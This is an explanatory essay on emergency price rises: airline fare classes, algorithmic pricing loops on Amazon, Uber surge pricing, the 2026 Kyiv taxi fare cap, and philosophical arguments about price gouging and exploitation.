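Airlines usually sell seats in the same cabin at several fares. Each fare belongs to a fare class, which has its own conditions (on refunds, for example) and a limited number of seats. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024) studied a large American airline where one department chose the fares and another decided how many seats to sell at each.

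Suppose a flight has 100 seats in four classes:

| Fare | Seats | Seats already sold when a buyer sees this fare |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | 40 | 0 to 39 |
| $250 | 30 | 40 to 69 |
| $400 | 20 | 70 to 89 |
| $900 | 10 | 90 to 99 |

A week before an ordinary flight, the airline might have sold 45 seats, so the next buyer sees $250. If a hurricane warning leads another 45 people to book, the next buyer sees $900. The advertised price has more than tripled, although the airline hasn't changed any of its four fares. This can happen without frightened buyers, since a football final could fill the seats just as quickly.

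The average fare rises by less than the price on the screen. If the ordinary flight leaves with 75 seats sold, the average ticket costs about $207. If the evacuation flight sells all 100, the average is $305, or 48 per cent more. People who could not book early pay most of the difference. They may have been waiting for an evacuation order or for their next pay cheque.

Families can pay even more, because booking systems commonly put everyone in a group into the same fare class. If only three $250 seats remain, a family of four may be offered four seats at $400 each, or $1,600 in total. Booking three seats together and the fourth separately would cost $1,150.

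Cheap seats can also disappear before they sell out. In 1972 Kenneth Littlewood, who worked for the British airline BOAC, published a rule for deciding when to stop selling them. With two fares, an airline should keep a seat for a late buyer if

expensive fare × chance of selling the seat at that fare > cheap fare

With fares of $150 and $600, the airline should hold a seat back whenever the chance of selling it for $600 is above 25 per cent. On a normal day, that might mean reserving ten seats. If bookings surge and the software predicts many more late buyers, it might reserve 40 and stop selling $150 tickets while the plane is still almost half empty.

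This second process is closer to an urgency effect, because the software is reserving seats for people predicted to pay more. In both cases, the airline can truthfully say that it did not raise its fares. To tell the two processes apart, an investigator would need to know how many seats each fare class had at the start and whether the software changed that number after the warning.

### Hurricane Irma and India's fare caps

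In September 2017 Florida ordered more than six million people to evacuate before Hurricane Irma. A widely shared tweet accused Delta Air Lines of raising a fare out of Miami from $547 to more than $3,200. The fare could easily have risen that much because cheaper fare classes had sold out or been closed, but a screenshot of the price cannot show which of these happened, or whether someone had entered a new fare.

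Airlines soon overrode their own systems. JetBlue and American Airlines capped fares on direct flights out of Florida at $99, and Delta capped fares on flights from the threatened area at $399. On the example flight, a $99 cap would cut the revenue from the last ten seats from $9,000 to $990. The cap would not add any seats, so it would not help anyone still looking after the plane filled up.

In early December 2025 IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled thousands of flights after failing to prepare for new rules on pilots' rest. Passengers rushed to other airlines, and the Press Trust of India found a one-stop economy ticket from Kolkata to Mumbai for about 90,000 rupees, roughly $1,000.

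On 6 December the government limited economy fares by distance, excluding taxes and airport charges:

| Length of flight | Maximum fare |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 km | 7,500 rupees |
| 500 to 1,000 km | 12,000 rupees |
| 1,000 to 1,500 km | 15,000 rupees |
| Over 1,500 km | 18,000 rupees |

The 90,000-rupee ticket between Kolkata and Mumbai cost five times the new maximum for flights of more than 1,500 km. The Indian government set limits for every airline, whereas passengers during Irma had to rely on individual airlines to limit their own fares. The Indian limits were also fixed amounts, so high fares before the crisis could not raise them. Under Uber's agreement with New York, four days of heavy surge pricing before an emergency could raise the limit.

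Air India said it had already been capping economy fares on its non-stop domestic flights since 4 December, to stop its revenue management systems from responding as usual to supply and demand. Airlines rarely acknowledge so directly that their software would otherwise have charged stranded passengers more. Air India added that it could not cap every combination of connecting flights and cabins that travel websites put together. Passengers can therefore still be offered expensive routes when each direct flight is capped, and those may be the only routes with seats.

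IndiGo's cancellations cut the number of seats before anyone's need increased, so scarcity probably caused most of the rise in fares, although some passengers were surely desperate too.

### How far airlines use learned pricing

Fare classes are decades old, and an airline can run them with forecasts and a few fixed rules. A learned pricing policy could choose a price directly from data and change it without waiting for a class to sell out. Delta has been the most open about moving toward this kind of pricing. In July 2025 its president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors that software from the Israeli company Fetcherr influenced about 3 per cent of Delta's domestic fares, and that the airline aimed to reach 20 per cent by the end of the year.

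Three American senators objected that this could let Delta find each traveller's "pain point". The airline replied that it does not set individual prices from personal data and has no plans to. That reply addresses personalised pricing but not evacuations, when software that uses only a route's total bookings and searches could still raise the fare for everyone leaving Miami.

No public evidence shows that Fetcherr's software has done this. The Irma fares date from before Delta adopted it, and Air India mentioned revenue management systems in its statement but did not say whether they learn. Both cases show that airlines' prices rise when seats run short, and older systems can raise them without learning anything about distress.

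### Online sellers that follow each other

Many sellers on Amazon use software that sets their prices based on other sellers' prices. To find these sellers, Chen, Mislove and Wilson tracked 1,641 best-selling products in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016). They identified more than 500 sellers whose prices closely followed another price, such as the lowest on offer or Amazon's own.

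When a pricing rule undercuts the cheapest rival by a dollar, the price can jump once that rival sells out, as in the earlier torch example. Two rules together can raise prices much further. Suppose a large shop sells a box of masks for $15. Ben's software stays 1 per cent below his cheapest rival, so he charges $14.85. Carla has better reviews, and her software stays 25 per cent above her cheapest rival, Ben, so she charges $18.56.

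Then the large shop, whose $15 price had been holding down both Ben's and Carla's, sells out. Carla is now Ben's cheapest rival, so his software raises his price to $18.38. Carla's software then raises hers to $22.97. Each round multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24. After five rounds Ben charges $43, and after ten he charges $125. Neither program has measured demand or has any information about the emergency.

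This happened with a real product in 2011, though not in a disaster. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook, for more than a million dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. The book reached $23,698,655.93 before someone intervened. Eisen suspected that the more expensive seller did not have a copy and would buy the other seller's if an order came in.

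Nobody paid $23 million for the book, so the error was harmless. A family that needs masks might well pay $43, so in an emergency a smaller version of the same loop can cost people money before anyone notices. Whether the loop raises or lowers prices depends on which sellers are left. If Ben and Carla both undercut, their prices will fall until one of them reaches a minimum. A maximum price in either program would stop a climb, but the seller has to set it before the emergency begins.

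The price shown on a product's page can also rise when no seller has raised theirs. Before Hurricane Irma, customers complained about the price of bottled water on Amazon. The company replied that it does not use surge pricing and that prices had not changed much, but that the cheaper offers were selling out, leaving more expensive ones from independent sellers. The same thing happens when an airline runs out of cheap seats, except that on Amazon the offers come from different sellers.

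### Amazon prices in early 2020

The best measurements of online prices in an emergency come from the start of the coronavirus pandemic. In March 2020 the American consumer group U.S. PIRG reported that most of the hand sanitisers and surgical masks it had checked on Amazon were priced at least 50 per cent above their 90-day average. About one in six of the products that Amazon sold itself had risen by that much. Independent sellers were therefore responsible for most, but not all, of the large increases.

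Cabral and Xu (2021), in *Seller Reputation and Price Gouging*, followed individual sellers. From mid-January to mid-March 2020, 3M masks cost on average 2.72 times Amazon's 2019 price. When masks were scarcest, sellers who entered the market after the outbreak charged about twice as much as established ones. Sellers with fewer reviews, who had less of a reputation to lose, also charged more. The results for Purell hand sanitiser were similar.

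Scarcity alone can hardly explain these differences, since new and established sellers offered the same masks in the same weeks. The differences are consistent with sellers keeping prices down when they need repeat customers. But new sellers may also have paid more for their stock, because many bought it after wholesale prices had risen.

The study has little information about software, and some of the most notorious sellers were individuals who collected their stock by van. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that two brothers had driven around Tennessee and Kentucky buying up sanitiser. They sold 300 bottles on Amazon for between $8 and $70 each, and had 17,700 left when the site stopped them. Amazon said that by 23 March it had removed more than half a million offers and suspended more than 3,900 seller accounts in the United States over coronavirus-related pricing.

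Amazon's own prices are more relevant to automation, because the company relies heavily on software to set them for millions of products. In September 2020 the campaign group Public Citizen reported that some essential goods sold by Amazon itself had cost up to about 1,000 per cent more than normal. Amazon replied that its systems are designed to offer customers the best price available online, and that it corrects errors quickly.

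If those systems match the lowest competing price, this could explain some of the increases. Suppose Amazon matches another shop's price of $4 for a bottle of soap, and that shop sells out. If the next lowest price is $12, matching it would triple Amazon's price. The software would be following its usual rule, and customers would still get the best price available online, as promised. However, Public Citizen's examples are extreme cases from a very large catalogue, and they do not show whether or how often this happened.

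Researchers can separate these explanations by following each seller's price instead of the price at the top of the product's page. Suppose Amazon sells masks for $10 and an independent shop sells them for $25. When Amazon runs out, the page price rises by 150 per cent, although the shop's price stays the same. If the shop's price then rises to $40, a person or program has raised it, and researchers can check whether a rival raised its price first.

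## Whether higher prices bring more supply in an emergency

The main economic defence of surge pricing in an emergency is that higher prices draw in more supply and direct it to the people who value it most. Researchers can test both claims. If the first is true, more drivers will work when pay rises and nothing else changes. If the second is true, the riders who drop out will be those who had the least to lose by waiting.

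### A concert and a failed surge

Hall, Kendrick and Nosko provide the best-known evidence for both claims. After a concert at Madison Square Garden, the number of Uber drivers in the area rose to as much as twice its earlier level. Nearly every request led to a ride, and waits hardly changed.

They compared that night with New Year's Eve, when a technical fault turned off surge pricing in New York for 26 minutes in the early morning, one of the busiest times of the year. While it was off, fewer than a quarter of requests led to a ride, and the average wait rose to about eight minutes.

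The fault is useful evidence because nobody chose when it would happen, but the two nights were very different. Drivers can come from the rest of Manhattan to serve a concert crowd that fills a few blocks, whereas on New Year's Eve people want cars all over the city. By turning off surge pricing, the fault also both cut drivers' pay and brought in riders who had been waiting for the fare to fall. Over 26 minutes, the rush of riders probably contributed more to the shortage of cars than the cut in pay did.

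Chen, Mislove and Wilson found a similar imbalance in data from San Francisco and Manhattan. Over small areas and short periods, surge pricing reduced demand strongly but increased the number of cars only weakly. Most of those surges ended within five minutes, which is barely enough time for a driver to cross a neighbourhood.

Higher fares can also increase the number of rides without attracting more drivers. Suppose 60 cars each make 15-minute trips. If drivers take three minutes to reach each rider, the fleet can complete 200 rides an hour. If too many people request cars and the software starts sending drivers to distant riders, the average pickup might take 15 minutes, and the fleet could complete only 120 rides an hour. A higher fare keeps pickups short by discouraging some requests. It would do this in an emergency even if no driver responded to higher pay, although a company could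 also keep pickups short by refusing to match riders with distant cars.

### Who gains from surge pricing

Economists often measure the benefit to buyers as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the price. Cohen, Hahn, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, estimated that UberX gave American riders a surplus of $6.8 billion in 2015. The estimate covers all UberX rides, including those at the normal fare, though Spann and colleagues credit the gain to surge pricing.

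Cohen and colleagues used surge pricing mainly to measure demand. Uber's software calculated an exact multiplier and then rounded it, so two riders in almost identical conditions, with exact multipliers of 1.249 and 1.251, saw 1.2 and 1.3. The researchers measured how a higher fare changed demand by comparing how many riders on each side of the rounding cutoff requested a car. Using nearly 50 million observations from four cities, they estimated that riders received about $1.60 in consumer surplus for every dollar they spent.

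A large surplus is not evidence that an emergency fare was good for riders. In the earlier example with 60 cars, 50 calm riders pay $20 each and have a combined surplus of $500. On the evening when 100 riders are frightened, 50 of them pay $60 each and have a combined surplus of $1,500. The surplus is three times as large because the frightened riders are more desperate to get away.

Castillo's work on Houston comes closer to measuring surge pricing, because it compares surge with a uniform price level. Under surge, riders gain and Uber loses slightly, as described earlier, while drivers lose about 1 per cent of gross revenue. The net gain is about 2 per cent. But these results are averages over ordinary weeks, and a limit that applies only in emergencies would leave everyday surge pricing, and most of that gain, in place.

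How much riders gain from a higher fare in an emergency depends on how many extra cars it attracts. In the earlier example, 300 frightened riders would each pay up to $120 for a ride that evening. The table compares three cases: a fare that just fills 60 cars, a $20 fare with cars assigned at random, and a higher fare that doubles the fleet.

| | $96 fare, 60 cars | $20 fare, 60 cars, by luck | $72 fare, 120 cars |
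|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of a ride to its rider | $108 | $70 | $96 |
| Total value of the rides | $6,480 | $4,200 | $11,520 |
| Riders' surplus | $720 | $3,000 | $2,880 |
| Fares paid | $5,760 | $1,200 | $8,640 |

With 60 cars, the $96 fare directs rides to people who would pay more for them, as the second claim predicts, and the rides' total value rises by more than half. But riders pay so much that their surplus falls by three-quarters. Even if the higher fare doubles the fleet, as happened around Madison Square Garden, riders as a group are still slightly worse off than with the $20 fare and 60 cars. They would be better off only with about 123 cars or more.

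This comparison makes the low fare look better than it is because it ignores waiting time and long pickups. Still, the economic case for emergency surge pricing, at least from riders' point of view, depends heavily on the first claim.

### Why a concert says little about an air raid

Drivers know about concerts in advance, so they can plan to be nearby, and some would come without surge pricing. They get no warning of a shooting, and police may have closed the roads. The higher fare then pays drivers to go towards danger, which some, such as those with children at home, may refuse to do at any price.

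Danger also makes it hard to measure how drivers respond to higher pay. Suppose 1,000 drivers are working when an air-raid alert begins, and 400 of them would stop at normal pay. Tripling pay persuades 150 of those 400 to continue. An observer sees only that fares tripled while the number of drivers fell from 1,000 to 750, and might conclude that higher pay had no effect. The same figures would appear if only 250 drivers had meant to stop and the extra pay had changed nobody's mind. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing groups of drivers who face the same danger for different pay.

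A long alert gives drivers more time to respond than a five-minute surge. Alerts in Kyiv happen often and can last for hours, so it is a much better place than New York to study whether higher prices bring more supply.

### Kyiv before the cap

During an alert, Kyiv's metro runs only between underground stations, so passengers cannot use it to cross the river. In early September 2026, after a week of constant drone attacks, officials were discussing a limit on taxi fares. Uklon, a Ukrainian ride-hailing company, warned that if the government held fares down, drivers would probably refuse orders and the market would practically stop during alerts, Finance.ua reported.

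Later that month, Uklon and its competitor Bolt described conditions without a cap. Demand rose by 30 to 50 per cent during alerts, and by more than 100 per cent near the railway station, business centres and large housing complexes. Fewer drivers were active because of the danger, traffic and satellite navigation failures. The longer an alert lasted, the fewer drivers stayed online and the longer riders waited. According to the local news site Твоє місто, the number of completed rides fell slightly.

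So the shortage came before the cap. Fares could rise several-fold, and on 8 October some reached 1,300 hryvnias during power cuts and a metro stoppage. Higher fares did not produce more rides than on a normal day, but they may have prevented a much bigger fall in rides. The companies' figures are consistent with both versions of the example above, the one in which pay kept 150 drivers working and the one in which it kept none.

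A growing share of riders went without a car. For example, if 95 of every 100 requests normally lead to a ride, and during an alert requests rise to 140 while rides fall to 90, the share of requests that lead to a ride drops from 95 to 64 per cent. The companies did not publish the actual shares.

Uklon's ride-hailing chief, Olena Orlova, told РБК-Україна in *Частка водіїв віком 60+ в Україні зросла на 22%* that drivers decide for themselves when to work, and that shelling the day before can affect their decision. She also said the number of active drivers was growing each year. The shortage during alerts is therefore at least partly due to registered drivers staying at home, and extra pay might persuade them to work.

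Food delivery offers a rough comparison. Bolt's delivery manager in Ukraine told РБК-Україна in June that couriers' pay had risen considerably, to an average of about 30,000 hryvnias a month, but that fewer couriers were online during active alerts. We can't infer from average earnings how couriers would respond to a large bonus for working through an alert.

### The cap and the unfilled orders

On 27 October, the day a Russian attack closed one of Kyiv's bridges, Bolt, Uklon, Uber and OPTI signed the memorandum with the government. During an alert, a ride with a base fare of 200 hryvnias can cost at most 350, and one with a base fare of 300 at most 525. The prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said the limit also applies when public transport stops or other emergencies disrupt travel in the city, according to РБК-Україна.

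The transport minister, Mykola Kalashnyk, said the limit starts when the authorities declare a red alert, the higher of two levels. It lasts until public transport and traffic over the bridges are fully back to normal, and for at least two hours after the all-clear. He added that in apps where riders propose their own fare, the recommended fare must stay within the limit, but a rider may offer up to twice the base fare, Фокус reported. If cars are scarce, drivers will presumably take the 400-hryvnia offers first, so riders in a hurry have a reason to offer more than 350.

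The cap's effect depends on how high fares would go without it. Under the simple division rule described earlier, if requests and drivers start in balance, a 40 per cent rise in requests and a 20 per cent fall in drivers give a multiplier of 1.75, which is equal to the cap, so the cap would change nothing. Near the railway station, where requests can double, the same fall in drivers gives a multiplier of 2.5, and the cap would cut the fare by 30 per cent. The real formulas are more complicated, but the cap probably has the most effect where cars are scarcest.

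Two days after the signing, Regionews.UA reported that fares had jumped again during alerts and declared in its headline that the memorandum had not helped. The agreement allowed increases of up to 75 per cent. If companies were raising fares by more than that, the cap was not yet working and could hardly have caused a shortage.

On 3 November, Uklon and Bolt said they could not fill some orders. Serhii Pavlyk, who runs Bolt in Ukraine, said there could be several times as many passengers as available drivers. Orlova again cited danger, traffic jams and navigation failures, and said the share of orders that ended in a ride was falling. She said that with fuel and maintenance costs rising fast, fares no longer compensated some drivers for the risk, while passengers were not always ready to pay more, according to KP.UA's *Uklon та Bolt повідомили про нестачу водіїв у Києві*.

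Neither company was quoted blaming the cap, although both had an interest in doing so. Orlova's remark about fares and risk fits the idea that the cap was keeping drivers away. But she attributed the problem to costs, and passengers who refuse to pay more would still refuse if the government removed the cap. She and Pavlyk also listed largely the same causes their companies had given in September.

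Uklon's strongest prediction, that the market would practically stop, did not come true in the first week. The cap could still be making an existing shortage somewhat worse. The companies could test this by publishing waiting times and the share of orders filled before and after 27 October, during red alerts of similar length at similar times of day. They could then subtract any change over the same period in another Ukrainian city that has frequent alerts but no cap. That would help separate the effect of the cap from that of rising fuel prices, but not from that of a change in the attacks on Kyiv.

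Both companies began letting drivers correct their location by hand because electronic jamming disrupts satellite navigation. Pavlyk said this change, which did not involve a higher fare, brought some drivers back to the app, shortened waits and reduced the number of unfilled orders, 24 Канал reported. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because a driver whom the app places in the wrong district cannot easily take a nearby order, whatever the fare.

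The memorandum also asks companies to share general data, where possible, on which areas have the highest demand, so that the authorities can plan transport for those areas. If it can still cross the river, a bus could replace dozens of taxis.

### Homes and seats

A driver can start work within minutes, but a house takes far longer to build. In the hours after a wildfire, a higher rent can only bring existing homes onto the market, such as spare rooms, second homes and houses whose owners will move out. An airline can add a flight if it has a spare plane and crew. Otherwise, a higher fare only determines who gets the remaining seats.

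Critics argued after the Los Angeles fires that California's rent limits kept some homes off the market. This is most plausible for houses that their owners had not been renting out. The state bases the limit for those houses on a federal estimate of local rents, rather than on an earlier rent, and sets it at 160 per cent of that estimate. Suppose the estimate for a large house is $4,000 a month, which makes the limit $6,400. An owner who would move in with relatives only for $9,000 a month will stay put, and a displaced family willing to pay that much will have one fewer house to choose from.

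To know how much this matters, one would need to count the homes that owners would have offered at higher rents. Even if higher rents do bring in more homes, they can be an expensive way to house people. Suppose 1,000 homes are already available at $4,000 a month, and letting rents rise to $6,000 brings in another 50. Tenants of the first 1,000 homes then pay an extra $2 million a month, or $40,000 a month for each home added. Allowing the higher rent only for the 50 new homes would bring in the same number without the extra $2 million.

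The same calculation can favour higher prices when sellers can bring goods in from elsewhere. If a shop 300 miles away sends a lorry-load of generators because the price is higher, supply may double by the next morning. But moving goods does not always help, since the brothers who bought up hand sanitiser increased the supply online by emptying local shelves.

### Paying drivers more while holding riders' fares

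A company can pay drivers more without charging riders more if somebody covers the difference. Uber did this after Hurricane Sandy and during the Sydney siege. The higher pay still gives drivers an incentive to work, but the fare no longer decides who gets a car.

Suppose that on the evening with 300 frightened riders, 120 drivers will work if each ride pays $72, and that drivers receive the whole fare. If riders pay only $20, someone else has to add $52 a ride, or $6,240 in total. At that fare, 250 people want the 120 cars. If the cars are assigned at random, riders' surplus rises to $6,000, more than twice what it is at a fare of $72, but the total value of the rides falls from $11,520 to $8,400 because some cars go to people who could easily have waited.

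A company can limit that loss without raising prices. It could give priority to trips out of the danger zone, encourage riders to share cars, or stop accepting orders when the nearest free driver is too far away. Each measure requires information the company may not have in the first few minutes, and riders who learn that trips out of the danger zone get priority may lie about where they are going.

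Cost is the more obvious limit, and it is why Uber went back to surge pricing after Sandy. The subsidy is much easier to afford when an attack lasts an evening than when a city is under attack for months. If a driver in Kyiv needs 600 hryvnias to accept a ride whose fare is capped at 350, the subsidy is 250 hryvnias. For 10,000 rides it would cost 2.5 million hryvnias, and there might be another alert the next day.

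Paying a bonus only to drivers who would otherwise stay home would be cheaper, but the company can't identify them. If it pays the bonus to anyone who logs on after an alert begins, drivers who are already working have a reason to log off first.

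## Moral objections and defences

The effect of a price on supply may not determine whether the price is fair to the buyer. Philosophers who write about price gouging therefore also ask whether the seller takes advantage of the buyer and who ends up with the goods.

### Taking advantage of someone with no alternative

To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*. Applied to an emergency fare, the objection runs like this:

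1. A person fleeing an attack has no good alternative to the ride.
2. The seller can charge far more than usual only because of this.
3. Charging more for that reason takes unfair advantage of the person.
4. It is wrong to take unfair advantage of people.

So the seller acts wrongly by charging the higher fare.

Most of the dispute is about what makes a price unfair. Surgeons also charge people who have no good alternative, but few people would call an ordinary surgical fee exploitation, so the objection needs a standard for a fair price. As Richard explains in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer popularised the idea that a price is exploitative when it departs from equilibrium because the market is defective. On this view, the fair price is roughly the price in a working competitive market.

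This standard gives an odd result in the earlier example with 60 cars. When 100 frightened riders want to leave, a monopolist charges $60 and competing drivers would charge $48, so $12 of the fare is exploitative. When 300 frightened riders want to leave, the fare is $96 with or without competition, so none of it is exploitative. Anyone who thinks the $96 fare is worse needs a different standard, such as the fare on an ordinary evening, and a reason why that price is still fair when so many more people want a car.

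Some philosophers doubt that market defects matter morally. *Price Gouging and Market Failure* argues that even if markets fail in disasters, this does not show that gouging is wrong or that the law should regulate it.

### The reply that the buyer gains

The best-known reply, which the philosopher Matt Zwolinski has used in defence of price gouging, compares the expensive sale with no sale. Wertheimer named the principle behind it the non-worseness claim. As set out in *Exploitation, Social Justice*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, it has this form:

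1. The seller has a right not to deal with the buyer at all.
2. The deal leaves the buyer no worse off than having no deal.
3. If both of these are true, making the deal cannot be morally worse than refusing to make it.

So a driver who charges $60 does nothing worse than a driver who stays at home.

A driver who charges $60 to a rider willing to pay up to $100 leaves that rider $40 better off, while a driver who stays home helps nobody. *Is Price-Gouging Good?* (2019), a post on a philosophy blog, adds that street merchants bring goods that people in a disaster zone need, while many richer people do nothing to help.

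The claim only ranks price gouging against neglect, so it does not show that either is acceptable. *Exploitation, Social Justice* notes that the claim seems to imply that most of us are worse than price gougers, and suggests that neglect might therefore be worse than we thought.

The defence that an expensive ride is better than no ride fits some sellers better than others. It fits a driver deciding whether to come in from the suburbs, but a company whose cars are already on the street could offer a lower fare instead. The defence also leaves out people who never get a ride. If ten people go without one at $60 while ten cars stand idle, the company has not made those people better off. A defender could answer that the company has a right not to serve them, but critics dispute that the only transport provider out of a danger zone has that right.

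### Who gets the goods

Jeremy Snyder (2009), in *Efficiency, Equity, and Price Gouging*, answers Zwolinski by looking beyond the buyer and seller to everyone who needs the goods. The argument is roughly this:

1. Everyone should have fair access to enough of the goods that a minimally flourishing life requires.
2. In a disaster, high prices give those goods to people with money and shut out people without it.

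So raising the price of essential goods in a disaster undermines something that people are owed.

Snyder grants that efficiency matters, but only as a means to fair access. According to Giberson's *Price Gouging*, Snyder accepts that markets generally allocate goods efficiently after a disaster. The objection can therefore hold even when there is good evidence that higher prices bring more supply. But if the extra supply reached more of the people in need, Snyder's goal would presumably count in favour of the higher price.

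The objection depends on the gap between need and willingness to pay. A simple way to express that gap is:

willingness to pay = benefit of the ride / value of a dollar to the rider

Of the two riders from earlier, one can pay $45 to reach a hospital and the other would pay $70 to be on time for dinner. Suppose the hospital trip is worth 90 units of wellbeing and the dinner trip 35. If a dollar is worth 2 units to the poorer rider, who is going to the hospital, and half a unit to the richer one, the trips are worth $45 and $70 to them. If only one car is left, any fare between those amounts gives it to the rider going to dinner.

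In *A price theory of price gouging*, Kominers and Dworczak (2025) propose that gouging occurs in a competitive market when cutting the price below the market-clearing level would increase people's total wellbeing. This definition replaces the vague word "excessive" with something economists can in principle calculate.

For the two riders, whether a $60 fare is gouging depends on who receives the money. The alternative is to charge $20 and toss a coin for the car. If a dollar is worth half a unit to the person who receives the fare, such as a wealthy shareholder, the $60 fare produces 35 units in total and the coin toss an average of 47.5, so the high fare is gouging. If the fare goes to a driver for whom a dollar is worth a full unit, the $60 fare produces 65 units and the coin toss an average of 57.5, so the high fare is not gouging. By this standard, Uber's decision to waive its own fees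 after Hurricane Sandy made the higher fares easier to defend.

Taylor points out that without dynamic pricing, coincidence and chance largely determine who gets a scarce product. Chance does not reliably send a car to the person who needs to reach a hospital either. Taylor gives the example of someone who books a last-minute flight to see a terminally ill relative and finds a seat because the high fare put off people with less pressing plans. But the same fare would also put off a poorer traveller in the same situation. Snyder's argument is strongest when a seller can keep the price low and directly put need first, for example by giving priority to trips out of a danger zone.

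### The duty of easy rescue

The philosopher Elizabeth Brake thinks gouging would be wrong even if it were neither exploitative nor unequal. *Price gouging and the duty of easy rescue* (2020) rests the case on a duty to help people in danger when helping costs little:

1. If you can save someone from danger at small cost to yourself, you must.
2. Raising the price of necessities in a disaster risks leaving people in danger whom the seller could easily have helped.

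So raising the price is wrong.

In The Conversation's *In Texas, price gouging during disasters is illegal*, Brake describes a hiker with spare water who offers to sell it for a large sum to another hiker who is lost and badly dehydrated. Even if the thirsty hiker can pay, the offer puts a life at risk for no good reason. Sellers also have to live, and the duty to help covers only small sacrifices, so Brake does not ask them to give their stock away.

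A natural objection is that the duty to rescue falls on everyone, so it seems unfair to enforce it only against the people who brought water. Brake answers with social contract theory, the idea that people accept shared obligations because all of them benefit. We pay for firefighters and paramedics because any of us may need them. When people are in danger because they lack food, water or shelter, society can pass part of the rescue work to those who sell these things. Brake also judges corporations differently from individual entrepreneurs. One plausible reason is that a large company can give up one night's extra profit more easily than someone who has just driven a van full of generators 300 miles.

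The duty of easy rescue clearly requires the company to fill the ten idle cars. Cutting the fare from $60 to $48 would carry ten more frightened people and cost the company $120, or $12 for each of them, which is a very small sacrifice for a rescue. With 300 people and only 60 cars, however, 240 people stay behind at any fare that fills the cars, so a lower fare changes who leaves but not how many.

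Finding more cars would help those 240, but it may not be cheap, as Uber found when it subsidised drivers' pay after Sandy. A duty of *easy* rescue might require such a subsidy on the night of an attack, but hardly through months of air raids.

### What people judge unfair

Most people object when a seller raises prices just because demand has jumped. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys carried out in Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985. One question was about a hardware shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people asked, 82 per cent called this unfair.

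People were much more forgiving when the seller's costs had risen. If a grocer paid 30 cents more for each lettuce during a shortage and raised the price by 30 cents, 79 per cent found it acceptable. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by dual entitlement, the idea that customers are entitled to the usual price and firms to their usual profit. A firm may therefore raise its price to protect its profit, but not to increase that profit at customers' expense.

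Judgements of fairness also depend on who gets the money. In a survey about a hypothetical shop that auctioned its last Cabbage Patch doll a week before Christmas, 74 per cent of respondents called the auction unfair, but only 21 per cent did when the proceeds went to UNICEF. Real customers may be harder to please, since Uber's promise to give its share of blizzard fares to the Red Cross did not stop the complaints.

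People also object to higher prices for goods that nobody urgently needs. Of the respondents, 63 per cent thought it unfair to charge 25 per cent more for Red Delicious apples when that variety was scarce but shops had plenty of others. Part of the hostility to emergency prices is therefore probably hostility to any price rise caused by a shortage.

Kahneman and colleagues describe what people think is fair and do not claim that people are right. They add that customers judge a price against what is normal, and that terms that seem unfair at first can become normal over time. Riders in a city with frequent surge pricing might stop objecting to it without the fares becoming any fairer.

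People are also more likely to accept a higher price when told that it could increase supply. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *Is the Price Right?*, gave 7,612 Americans and Canadians descriptions of a company that raises its price after a jump in demand, and of the same company under a government price cap. The products included hand sanitiser and a medicine. When the description left out possible effects on supply, 20.7 per cent accepted the uncapped price. When the description mentioned that higher prices could attract new sellers or bring in goods from elsewhere, 43.5 per cent did.

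That is a large change, but most people were still opposed. Those who favoured the cap mainly wrote that companies were taking advantage of customers, which is close to the philosophers' charge of exploitation. The experiment measures what people would accept if higher prices had these benefits. In a real emergency the benefits may be in doubt, as they are in Kyiv.

### Scarcity and urgency

A price rise caused by scarcity is usually easier to defend than one caused by urgency. When 300 people want 60 cars, most of them will go without one at any fare, so there has to be some way to decide who rides. If there are plenty of cars but the riders are frightened, everyone could leave at the ordinary fare. A higher fare then turns some riders away and charges the rest more, without helping anyone else get a car.

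The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas objected to this second kind of rise. In a passage that Elias and colleagues quote, he says that a seller who loses nothing by parting with a thing should not charge extra just because the buyer gains a great deal from it. The buyer's advantage comes from "a circumstance affecting the buyer" and not from the seller, which is also true when the buyer fears an attack.

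Urgency can also create a shortage. On the evening with 100 frightened riders and 60 cars, 83 people would accept the ordinary $20 fare, so the company has too few cars even though no more people than usual have opened the app. The fare has to reach $48 before requests fall to 60. A defender of scarcity pricing can justify the rise to $48 but not the $12 charged above that, because the company could drop the extra $12 and still have a car for every rider willing to pay. A useful moral test is therefore whether the seller could lower the price without running out, which is easier to check than the seller's motives or the riders' fear.

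A price that passes this test is not necessarily fair. The $96 fare passes because every car is full, but who gets a ride still depends partly on wealth, so Snyder's objection fully applies.

### One fare for everybody or a fare for each person

The survey by Kahneman and colleagues includes a case of personal pricing without a computer. A landlord learns that a tenant's new job is nearby, guesses that the tenant will want to stay, and adds $40 a month to the planned rent increase. Of 157 people, 91 per cent called this unfair. The questions differ too much to compare this figure directly with the 82 per cent who objected to the higher price for snow shovels, but the researchers concluded that deliberately exploiting one person's special dependence is exceptionally offensive.

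There are good reasons to think a personal price is worse, starting with the loss of the protection that less desperate customers give the others under a shared fare. A shared price is also easier to challenge. If everyone near an attack sees a fare of $60, they can compare screenshots and complain together, as riders did in Sydney. Someone who is the only one shown $60 may never find out that the neighbours saw $20.

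Personalised prices can also help people with less money. Taylor cites a study of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter in which 63 per cent of customers would have faced lower prices under personalised pricing, although customers' total benefit would have fallen by about 25 per cent. A discount for people who could not otherwise afford to escape would be easy to defend, but the software cannot easily identify them.

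The duty of rescue conflicts with the objection to exploitation if the company knows exactly what each of the 100 frightened riders would pay. It could then offer the ten idle cars for between $48 and $60 without lowering anyone else's fare, so 60 people would escape instead of 50. But every passenger would pay the most they were willing to pay, $84 on average, so the ride would be worth no more to them than the fare. Brake's argument favours this outcome over a single $60 fare because it leaves fewer people in danger, but these fares would be wrong under almost any account of exploitation.

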